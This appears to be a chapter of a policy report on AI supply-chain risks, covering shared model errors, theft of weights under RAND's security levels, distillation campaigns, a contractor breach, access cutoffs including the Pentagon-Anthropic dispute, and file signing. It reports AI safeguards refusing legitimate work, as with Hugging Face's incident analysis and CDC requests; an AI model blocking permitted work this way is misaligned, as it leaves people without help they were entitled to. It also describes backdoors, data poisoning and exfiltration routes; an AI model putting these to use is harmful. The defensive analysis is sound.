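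Changing a model's instructions gives some protection. Nief and colleagues trained a model on number lists from a wolf-loving teacher, with a standard instruction at the start of each example. The model named the wolf in about 50 per cent of its answers when the same instruction was present, but in only 13 per cent without it. But Kohli's panel still had only 2.0 to 2.5 effective votes after its instructions were reworded, and the file-path backdoor worked just as well with paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. We therefore can't assume that a company's own instructions will prevent a flaw from appearing.

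Laboratory tests can also understate how often models fail together. Most of them use multiple-choice questions, and when dozens of models answer one, at least one will probably be right by luck. Most real requests don't come with a list of options. When Chen gave models difficult science questions without options, all of them failed on the same 12.7 per cent.

Customers of the same model often run different versions of it, so a new fault may not reach all of them. But a provider that updates the model behind its API can change the answers for many customers at once. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent over three months. The drop could have affected companies with unrelated products if they relied on that ability.

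The LAION-5B case shows that a flaw in a shared dataset can reach many models outside the laboratory, but researchers found the flaw by examining the data, not by seeing the models fail together. The Cloudflare outage affected competing chatbots at the same time, but its cause was a shared network provider. The studies of similar errors didn't follow models in commercial use, so they can't show how often separately built commercial models have failed together.

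To confirm this, investigators would need records from several companies showing the same kind of error at about the same time. They would also have to rule out a common base model, dataset or network provider. Companies rarely publish these records, and a wrong answer usually triggers no alert, so such an incident could easily go unrecognised.

Shared errors can also do harm without happening at the same time. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected AI model to rank them, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these people were probably unsuitable, and human recruiters would have agreed about many of them too. But an applicant whom the models underrated for the same bad reason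 could apply to firms for months without learning why every firm rejected them.

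## Theft of models and secrets from a few developers

A developer that keeps its weights private can repair a flawed model, refuse a customer or switch off the whole service. It has no such control over a stolen copy. The thief can run the model on other computers and train away its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it.

### Why the best models are worth stealing

Training a leading model costs far more than running one, and someone who steals the weights pays only the running costs. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time.

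A stolen model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers can still do so after better models come out, even though it loses commercial value. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), the computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, while better methods have made each unit of computing about three times as effective a year. Together these gains amount to a factor of about 15 a year, so a stolen model may soon look dated.

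Concentration leaves fewer places for a secret to leak from, but it makes each leading developer a more frequent target. Suppose that hackers attempt 100 break-ins a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of success. If 50 developers had equally good models, each would face two attempts and a 4 per cent risk of losing its weights. If only five had such models, each would face 20 attempts and a 33 per cent risk. To get back to 4 per cent, the five would need defences good enough to cut the success rate of each attempt to about 0.2 per cent.

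### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. It then described a security level (SL) meant to stop each class.

| Level | Attack it is meant to stop | People and time | Budget | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, days | $1,000 | Login controls, standard security products |
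| SL2 | Professionals seeking easy targets | One person, weeks | $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, months | $1 million | Access through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top priorities | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | Weights on an isolated network, except when serving users |

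The budgets are upper limits for a single operation. They exclude tools an agency has already built, and an insider may need very little money.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and warns that a strong defense against one does not make up for gaps elsewhere. For example, even perfect encryption does little to protect the weights if an engineer has left an unprotected copy on a test server.

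The higher levels therefore require several independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 30 per cent chance of getting past each layer, two layers would let through 9 per cent of attacks, four 0.8 per cent and eight fewer than one in 10,000. These figures are far too low if one administrator's account can switch off every layer, as the LiteLLM owner's token could switch off that project's release controls.

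The size of the weights can also help the defender, because limiting how fast data can leave a data centre slows theft. A two-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, which would take about four and a half hours to send at a billion bits per second but six months at a million bits per second. Ordinary answers are much smaller. If a token takes four bytes, the slower connection can still carry about 30,000 tokens a second, enough for 300 people who each receive 100 tokens a second. But a million simultaneous users would need over three billion bits per second, and at that rate a thief who could disguise the weights as answers would need less than an hour and a half. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and cheap and others expecting them to do little except harm legitimate use.

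In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out initial requirements for AI data centres, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to meet them. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, also expects AI to make poorly funded attackers more capable. If so, the attacker budgets in RAND's study will understate what a small group can do.

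### What developers say about their defences

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced stronger protections for the model's weights, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve some actions. Under its policy, the protections were meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but not state hackers who single out the company or insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle weights. This goal resembles SL3 in the outsiders it covers, but SL3 also covers theft by a senior researcher.

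Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses RAND's levels to recommend how well developers should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. These recommendations are not claims that the company has reached those levels.

RAND's security levels are guidance, with no certification. A developer could adopt every measure listed for SL3 and still make a mistake in implementing one. A better test than checking the list, and one that RAND includes in SL3, is to pay skilled outsiders to try to steal the weights, with access to the system's design and code. Developers have good reason to keep the details of such a test secret, but they could still publish who carried it out, what it covered and whether the testers got the weights.

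Some of the gaps may be basic. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though less and less often. Any developer that allows this falls short of SL2.

### Intruders, employees and trusted recipients

Outsiders often begin by attacking something far less protected than the weights. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores passwords. Attackers got in through media software on an employee's home computer, using a flaw that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Attackers can also buy a USB cable for $180 that gives them remote control of a computer.

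The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, so the breach would not have yielded model weights, but it might have yielded useful research ideas.

Employees can steal secrets without breaking in. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began uploading confidential documents about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account in May 2022. Ding evaded Google's monitoring by copying the text into a note-taking program and turning the notes into PDFs. Google noticed only in December 2023, after another upload. By then Ding had founded a start-up in China. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

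In the two best-known leaks of model weights, the developer had given the weights to outsiders and relied on them to keep the files private. Meta's LLaMA appeared on a file-sharing network in March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that someone working for an early customer had leaked one of its models. Neither leak involved a hacker or an employee of the developer, so they provide little evidence of how well a developer can guard weights that never leave its own machines.

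Reducing the number of people with access to the weights is an obvious defence. If each authorised person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, 1,000 people would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak, and 30 people a 3 per cent chance. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer can't protect its weights unless it cuts the number of people with access to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers experiment with a model without being able to copy it would make it easier to restrict access without disrupting their work.

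### Secrets small enough to remember

A developer's methods are harder to guard than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight may be a training program of tens of thousands of lines, or it may be an idea that someone can explain over dinner, in which case limits on outgoing data can't stop it from leaking.

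Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using two-year-old methods would need about eight times as much computing as one using the latest. Stealing the newer methods could close that gap, and the thief could use them again in later models, but would still need chips, data and good engineers. Stolen weights are useful to many more people, because running a finished model takes much less skill than training one.

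The study lists 44 ways to obtain insights. Six were not in the work on weights, including looking over someone's shoulder, questioning former employees and drawing secrets out in friendly conversation. The experts worried most about human spying, and they thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or careless former staff. Only 20 experts took part and they gave yes-or-no ratings, so the results are informed opinion and don't measure how often these methods are used.

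Developers can also leak secrets by accident. In spring 2026 Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a file it posted to a public package registry, according to Halborn's *Explained* (2026).

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main proposed defence is compartmentalisation, which gives each person only the part of a secret that their work requires. This adds little burden at the lower levels, but at the two highest it could mean shielded rooms, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and conversations. Imposing all of this would reduce leaks but might also lead to fewer discoveries, because researchers get many of their ideas from colleagues on other projects.

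### Learning from another model's answers

An attacker can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by training a weaker model on its answers. This is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors to distill them.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

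| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Programming and use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Programming, data analysis, operating a computer |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading answers |

DeepSeek asked Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which would give another model worked examples to learn from. It also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. A developer can use these grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so it needs fewer human graders. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

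Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. The campaigns averaged only about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on the same request.

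Distillation is cheap compared with training a leading model from scratch. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens and the price was $15 per million tokens, they would have cost about $250,000 in total. The buyer would still need its own good base model and the chips to train it. Stolen weights would give the buyer the original model, but distillation would produce an imitation, probably strongest in the areas the buyer had asked about.

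Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and information from other firms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it competes with all three companies, and it published its conclusions without the underlying records.

The evidence that these developers copied Claude is stronger than the evidence for how much copying helped them. Anthropic argues that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that this supports export controls on chips, but it gives no comparison of models trained with and without Claude's answers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges seem too few to explain most of its progress, although a small set of well-chosen examples can make a real difference in post-training.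 Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, which is plausible, but developers can add their own.

In response, Anthropic has built programs that detect suspicious patterns, tightened its checks on some kinds of accounts, and shared information with other developers and cloud providers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. This is difficult because a clear explanation helps a student model for much the same reasons it helps a person.

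### The contractor they share

Competing developers often buy training data from the same contractors. Scale AI was working for Meta and three of its competitors when Meta bought nearly half of it. Google and OpenAI then moved to end their work with Scale, as Reuters and Bloomberg reported in June 2025. A contractor's instructions and examples can reveal what a developer wants its next model to do and where the current one fails.

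A developer gains little by leaving a contractor if the replacement also works for its competitors. Mercor, a start-up in San Francisco, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help train models. Its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*) and Google (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

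The malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026 gave an intruder a way into Mercor. PyPI blocked the release within hours, but Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says the intruder had access to some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. Nolan reports that the samples it published appeared to include Slack data and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Martin reports that Australian police have since charged two men they believe belong to TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack.

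It is much less clear what the developers lost. Unconfirmed reports in April suggested the intruder had obtained customers' datasets and details of secret projects. After an investigation with outside experts, Mercor (2026) said the effect on customer information was "very limited" because many customers run the work on their own platforms. It also said the breach had exposed sensitive information about only a small fraction of its nearly five million experts. Mercor has better information than the gang or anonymous commentators, but it has a strong interest in reassuring its customers. It has not said publicly which customers the breach affected.

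Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, according to an extract from a Wall Street Journal report (Bindley, 2026, *USA*). By late April contractors had filed at least seven class actions over data that allegedly included recorded interviews, facial scans and screenshots of their computers. Mercor disputes the claims.

In June Mercor said that all the frontier labs had increased their work with it in recent months. The headline of Dina's July article said the breach had "cost it Meta". Both could be true if Mercor didn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Investors were by then discussing a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October. The developers may have concluded that they had lost little, or they may have struggled to find another company that could supply so many experts.

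An intruder at a shared contractor might also be able to sabotage several developers' models at once by adding poisoned examples to their fine-tuning data. In its account, Mercor mentioned downloads but not altered data. Developers that receive data from a breached contractor should still compare it with copies made before the intrusion.

Halborn also reports that unauthorised people used Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had held back because it could find unknown software flaws. This is less serious than stealing the model, because Anthropic can cut off the intruders' access as long as the weights stay on its systems.

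### The few people who can run and protect these systems

Cen and colleagues describe technical talent as highly concentrated, but their map counts organisations, not the people who could train or defend a leading model. Pay gives a rough indication of how scarce those people are. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Even if only a handful of people received such offers, Meta evidently thought they were very hard to replace.

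Security specialists with the most advanced skills may be just as scarce. For SL4, RAND calls for a team that has dealt with intelligence agencies and can find software flaws nobody else knows about. Few people outside governments and the largest technology companies have had the chance to learn these skills. The attackers don't have the same shortage. RAND cites testimony by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Presumably only a tiny fraction of them are assigned to AI developers, but even 1,000 people, the size of RAND's largest class of operation, would be well under 1 per cent of the total.

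So few people know how to build a leading model that recruiting one of them can be an alternative to stealing files. A researcher who changes jobs may lawfully take general skills but not documents or trade secrets, and this limit is hard to enforce when the secret is an idea. Employers also risk hiring an impostor. An American woman who pleaded guilty in 2025 had helped North Koreans pose as remote workers at more than 300 US companies. The scheme was mainly meant to earn money for North Korea and wasn't aimed at AI developers, but a spy could apply for a job in the same way.

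Strict access rules also make a developer more dependent on the few experts who still have access. If only five people can repair the system that holds the weights, fewer people could steal the weights, but the developer may have a long outage if three of the five leave for a competitor. The developer can train more people to repair the system without letting any of them copy the weights, for instance by requiring two people to approve each sensitive action.

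## When a supplier or a government cuts off access

After the intrusion of July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack log with AI agents running on leading commercial models, which it reached through their APIs. This required sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The services were still running, but Hugging Face couldn't use them for this work because of rules its suppliers had intended for other users.

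The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on the company's own machines. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and that it is sharing that experience with the providers.

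That advice is easier to follow for a company that has its own accelerators and knows open models well. Hugging Face also had nothing built around the models that refused, so it could change models quickly. A company whose products already depend on one model has much more to lose, and its access can end in several ways:

| What happens | Who decides | Usual warning |
|---|---|---|
| Refused request | The provider, through automatic safeguards | None |
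| Account closure | The provider | None, or a few days |
| Regional ban | The provider or a government | From none to a few weeks |
| Government order | The customer's government or the supplier's | Often none |
| Restricted release | The provider | Access never begins |
| Retirement of a model | The provider | Usually weeks or months |
| Unannounced change | The provider | None |

### Closed accounts and closed regions

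In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes programming tools, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all its direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. News reports had said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. Suppliers are normally free to choose their customers, but Windsurf's customers wanted Claude in particular, and Anthropic sold a programming tool of its own. Cen and colleagues map the industry partly because a few firms that control a scarce input have this kind of power to set the terms on which others get it.

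Regional bans affect many customers at once. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, about two weeks after warning affected developers. Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in a country it doesn't serve, wherever the company operates. For example, a software company in Singapore would lose access if a Chinese parent held 60 per cent of its shares, even if all its staff and customers were there.

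Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that some had been using foreign subsidiaries to get around the earlier ban. The new rule probably stops companies that answer questions about their ownership honestly. It is less effective against companies determined to evade it, since the Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of copying Claude had got access through resellers.

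A government's actions can also lead a supplier to cut off a customer in another country. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, after the European Union, but not India, imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

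In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This was an unusual case of a customer cutting off its supplier, partly out of concern that Anthropic might end the department's access.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude wasn't reliable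 enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law wasn't written for what AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

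Several agencies acted within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a platform that serves other agencies. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to work out what depended on Claude and what could replace it. Ideally, an organisation would have this information before it loses access.

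The Department's formal case rested largely on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He cited the company's refusal to allow all lawful uses, what he described as its demand for a role in approving operations, and its increasing hostility in the press. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. This was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to media reports that Anthropic gave the court (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic said it did not object to that use and called the episode a misunderstanding.

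In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Department's position, raises the more general concern that operational uncertainty arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic replied that it couldn't interfere with a model after delivering it. The Department and its contractors run their own copies, which don't change by themselves. Anthropic can't see the military's requests, alter the model or switch it off, and its restrictions exist only in the contract. The Department and cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. The company had also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

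### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Enacted after concern in Congress about attacks through global suppliers in 2010 | Passed in 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also covers "manipulating" a product |
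| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Department, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had no reasonable basis for calling it a saboteur. The Department's records contained no explanation of how Anthropic could disable a delivered model, and government lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. They argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin also pointed to an email that Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, in which he said the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. She set aside the designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but left the Department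 free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the broader 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the Department can't use the same version forever. The majority also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

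Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" requires deliberate deception, because the words around it in the law describe sabotage and malice, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The rulings differ more clearly on whether the Department was punishing Anthropic for its speech.

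Lin's finding that Anthropic could not switch off a model already in use is convincing, because the government produced no evidence that it could and stopped relying on that claim. The Department's concern about refusals is more reasonable, because a model can refuse requests without anyone switching it off. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Hugging Face had a similar problem with other models a year later. However, any developer's next model could have the same problem, and the Department could have dealt with it by testing new versions or changing supplier. Dropping a supplier also makes a customer more dependent on those that remain. If a customer uses four suppliers equally and excludes one, its HHI rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

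### What contractors had to do

Hegseth's announcement seemed to bar a company selling boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Government lawyers took a narrower position in court. After an early ruling in April, JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained that contractors could still deal with Anthropic but could not use its products in Department work on the sensitive systems covered by the 2018 law.

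Even this narrower rule is hard to apply. A contractor that sells nothing containing Claude might still have engineers who use it to write code, or buy from a supplier whose engineers do. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported in July that companies were receiving inconsistent demands to certify compliance. Some large contractors had drafted their own forms, so a smaller firm further down the chain might have to certify something different from what the government required. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to give up Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Maintaining two sets of tools, and the records to keep them apart, may cost more than using one set that is allowed everywhere. A supplier under a narrow ban can therefore lose many customers that the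 ban doesn't legally cover.

Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the measures took effect, its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients would fall by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. These are the company's own estimates, though the government offered no evidence against them.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary almost unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings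 in three major cases since 2018. Of the two designations, only the one under the 2018 law remains in force until a court decides otherwise.

*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration that was not entirely aligned on Anthropic. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its ban on the company, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, had begun using Anthropic's newest model.

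### Models for approved customers only

That model was Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from general sale. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing to use Mythos for cyber defence, and gave access to selected partners, including government agencies.

By November Anthropic had turned this into a regular arrangement. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes one underlying model released under two names. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

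Suppose 1,000 people want to use an AI model to find software flaws, and ten of them are criminals. If the provider refuses everyone, it stops the ten criminals but also denies the model to 990 honest people. If it instead checks applications, it might approve 60 per cent of the honest applicants and 5 per cent of the criminals. It would then give access to 594 honest people and an average of 0.5 criminals, and 396 honest people would still go without. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how much damage one criminal could do with the model, which nobody knows precisely.

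The people left out may also be the ones who most need help. A security company can easily show what it does, but an unpaid volunteer who maintains a popular open-source tool might struggle to. People without access can still benefit indirectly, because when an approved user finds and reports a flaw in shared software, everyone gets the repair. This works less well for a hospital that wants to examine its own private software or has just been attacked. An intrusion can be over in a weekend, which may not leave enough time to apply for access.

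Restricting access to a model doesn't guarantee that only approved people use it, as Anthropic found when outsiders used an earlier version of Mythos. The restriction also loses much of its value once another developer releases an equally capable model without restricting access. Until then, it gives defenders a head start on finding and repairing flaws.

### When a model retires

Providers retire old models because keeping each one available ties up accelerators and staff. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users objected, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within about a day. Companies that used GPT-4o through the API kept access throughout.

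API customers usually get more warning. In 2025, for example, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Sixty days is plenty for a company with one simple chatbot. But suppose a bank has ten products built on the model, and its only testing team needs two weeks to test each one with a replacement. In 60 days, the team will finish only four.

The replacement may be a better model and still cause trouble. Cesarano and Monperrus describe three ways in which other parts of a system can depend on one particular model without anyone having recorded it:

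- **Adapted weights.** A small set of weights trained to adjust one base model won't normally work with another.
- **Search indexes.** Some search tools use a model to turn each document into a list of numbers. If that model retires, the company has to process every document again with a new one.
- **Output format.** A program may expect answers laid out in the way the old model happened to write them.

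Ordinary software installers check whether packages are compatible, but no such tool checks these connections, so a company may discover them only when the old model is gone. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but the promise doesn't give customers a right to keep using the models.

### Changes that nobody announces

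A provider can also change a model without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reports the best-known evidence, a fall in GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers between March and June 2023.

The first version of that study reported a fall from about 98 to 2 per cent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University noticed that every number in the test was prime, so a model that couldn't recognise primes would score 100 per cent if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime". GPT-4 had largely switched from the first answer to the second. A later version of the study added an equal number of non-primes, and accuracy then fell from 84 to 51 per cent. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50 per cent on the new test, which the March version clearly beat and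 the June version barely did.

Narayanan and Kapoor also stressed that a change in behaviour isn't the same as a loss of ability. The June model might have done well if someone had asked the question differently. But if a company has spent months adjusting its instructions to one version, its product gets worse either way.

People using GPT-4 on the ChatGPT website had no earlier version to return to. Cesarano and Monperrus write that this was true of GPT-4's users in general, but programmers using the API could request the March version by its dated name. Those who requested simply "gpt-4" moved to the June version automatically. OpenAI did not announce until September 2025 that it would shut down the March version, in March 2026.

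API customers of the major providers can usually still choose between a fixed model version and a general name that always points to a recent one. The provider promises not to retrain or replace a fixed version before retiring it. Customers who use the general name get improvements automatically, but also unexpected changes. Ordinary chatbot users often can't choose a fixed version.

Using a fixed version of a model keeps the weights the same, but answers also depend on the software and chips that run it. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse, although the company had not changed the weights. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. Anthropic took weeks to work out the causes, partly because the faults overlapped and affected customers in different ways. A customer using a fixed version could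 have seen its answers get worse with no change in the version number.

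## Checking what suppliers deliver

Customers who rely on a version number are trusting the supplier to have delivered what it says it has, but customers who receive a file can check it themselves. Suppose a hospital wants a model that sorts scan reports. A developer trains a base model, a medical software company fine-tunes it, a volunteer compresses the result to run on ordinary computers, and the hospital downloads the compressed file from a public repository. Hashes, signatures, attestations and bills of materials can each catch some of the problems that could arise along the way.

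### From training to the hospital's computer

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. If the hash the hospital calculates from its copy matches the one the volunteer published, the file arrived unchanged. But an intruder who can replace the file on a web page can usually replace the hash beside it too.

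A signature ties the hash to the publisher's identity. The publisher combines the hash with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. An intruder at the repository could replace the file but couldn't sign the new one in the publisher's name. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter the weights between training and publication.

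An attestation is a signed statement about a file, such as how it was made and from what. The medical company could attest that it started from a base model with a particular hash. The signature proves who made the statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. CoSAI leaves customers to decide whose statements to accept, and to trust a publisher less if one of its statements turns out to be false. Customers can make that adjustment only after somebody discovers the false statement.

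A bill of materials lists what a product contains, such as its base model, datasets and software packages. It is most useful after someone finds a problem in one of these components. If a package contains malware, for example, a hospital can search its lists for that package instead of asking every supplier.

| What goes wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| An attacker poisons the base model's training data | None of these checks, though a bill of materials helps to find affected models later |
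| An insider alters the weights before publication | A signature made when training ended |
| The medical company starts from the wrong base model | An attestation with the base model's hash |
| The volunteer changes some weights while compressing | Repeating the compression and comparing hashes |
| An intruder replaces the file in the repository | The publisher's signature |
| An error damages the download | A hash |
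| Somebody discovers a flaw in a dependency | A bill of materials |

### A valid signature on malware

The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 had a valid signature because the project's release system "built, signed and published" it, as LiteLLM's incident reports confirm. Requiring a valid signature could have stopped the malicious March versions, which bypassed the release system, but LiteLLM began signing its container images only afterwards.

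An attestation might have helped in October. The attacker made the release system take its code from the repository "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm", according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). An attestation recording the code's source would have included the extra hyphen, as long as the attacker couldn't edit it. A customer's software would also have had to check the exact name, since few people would notice the difference.

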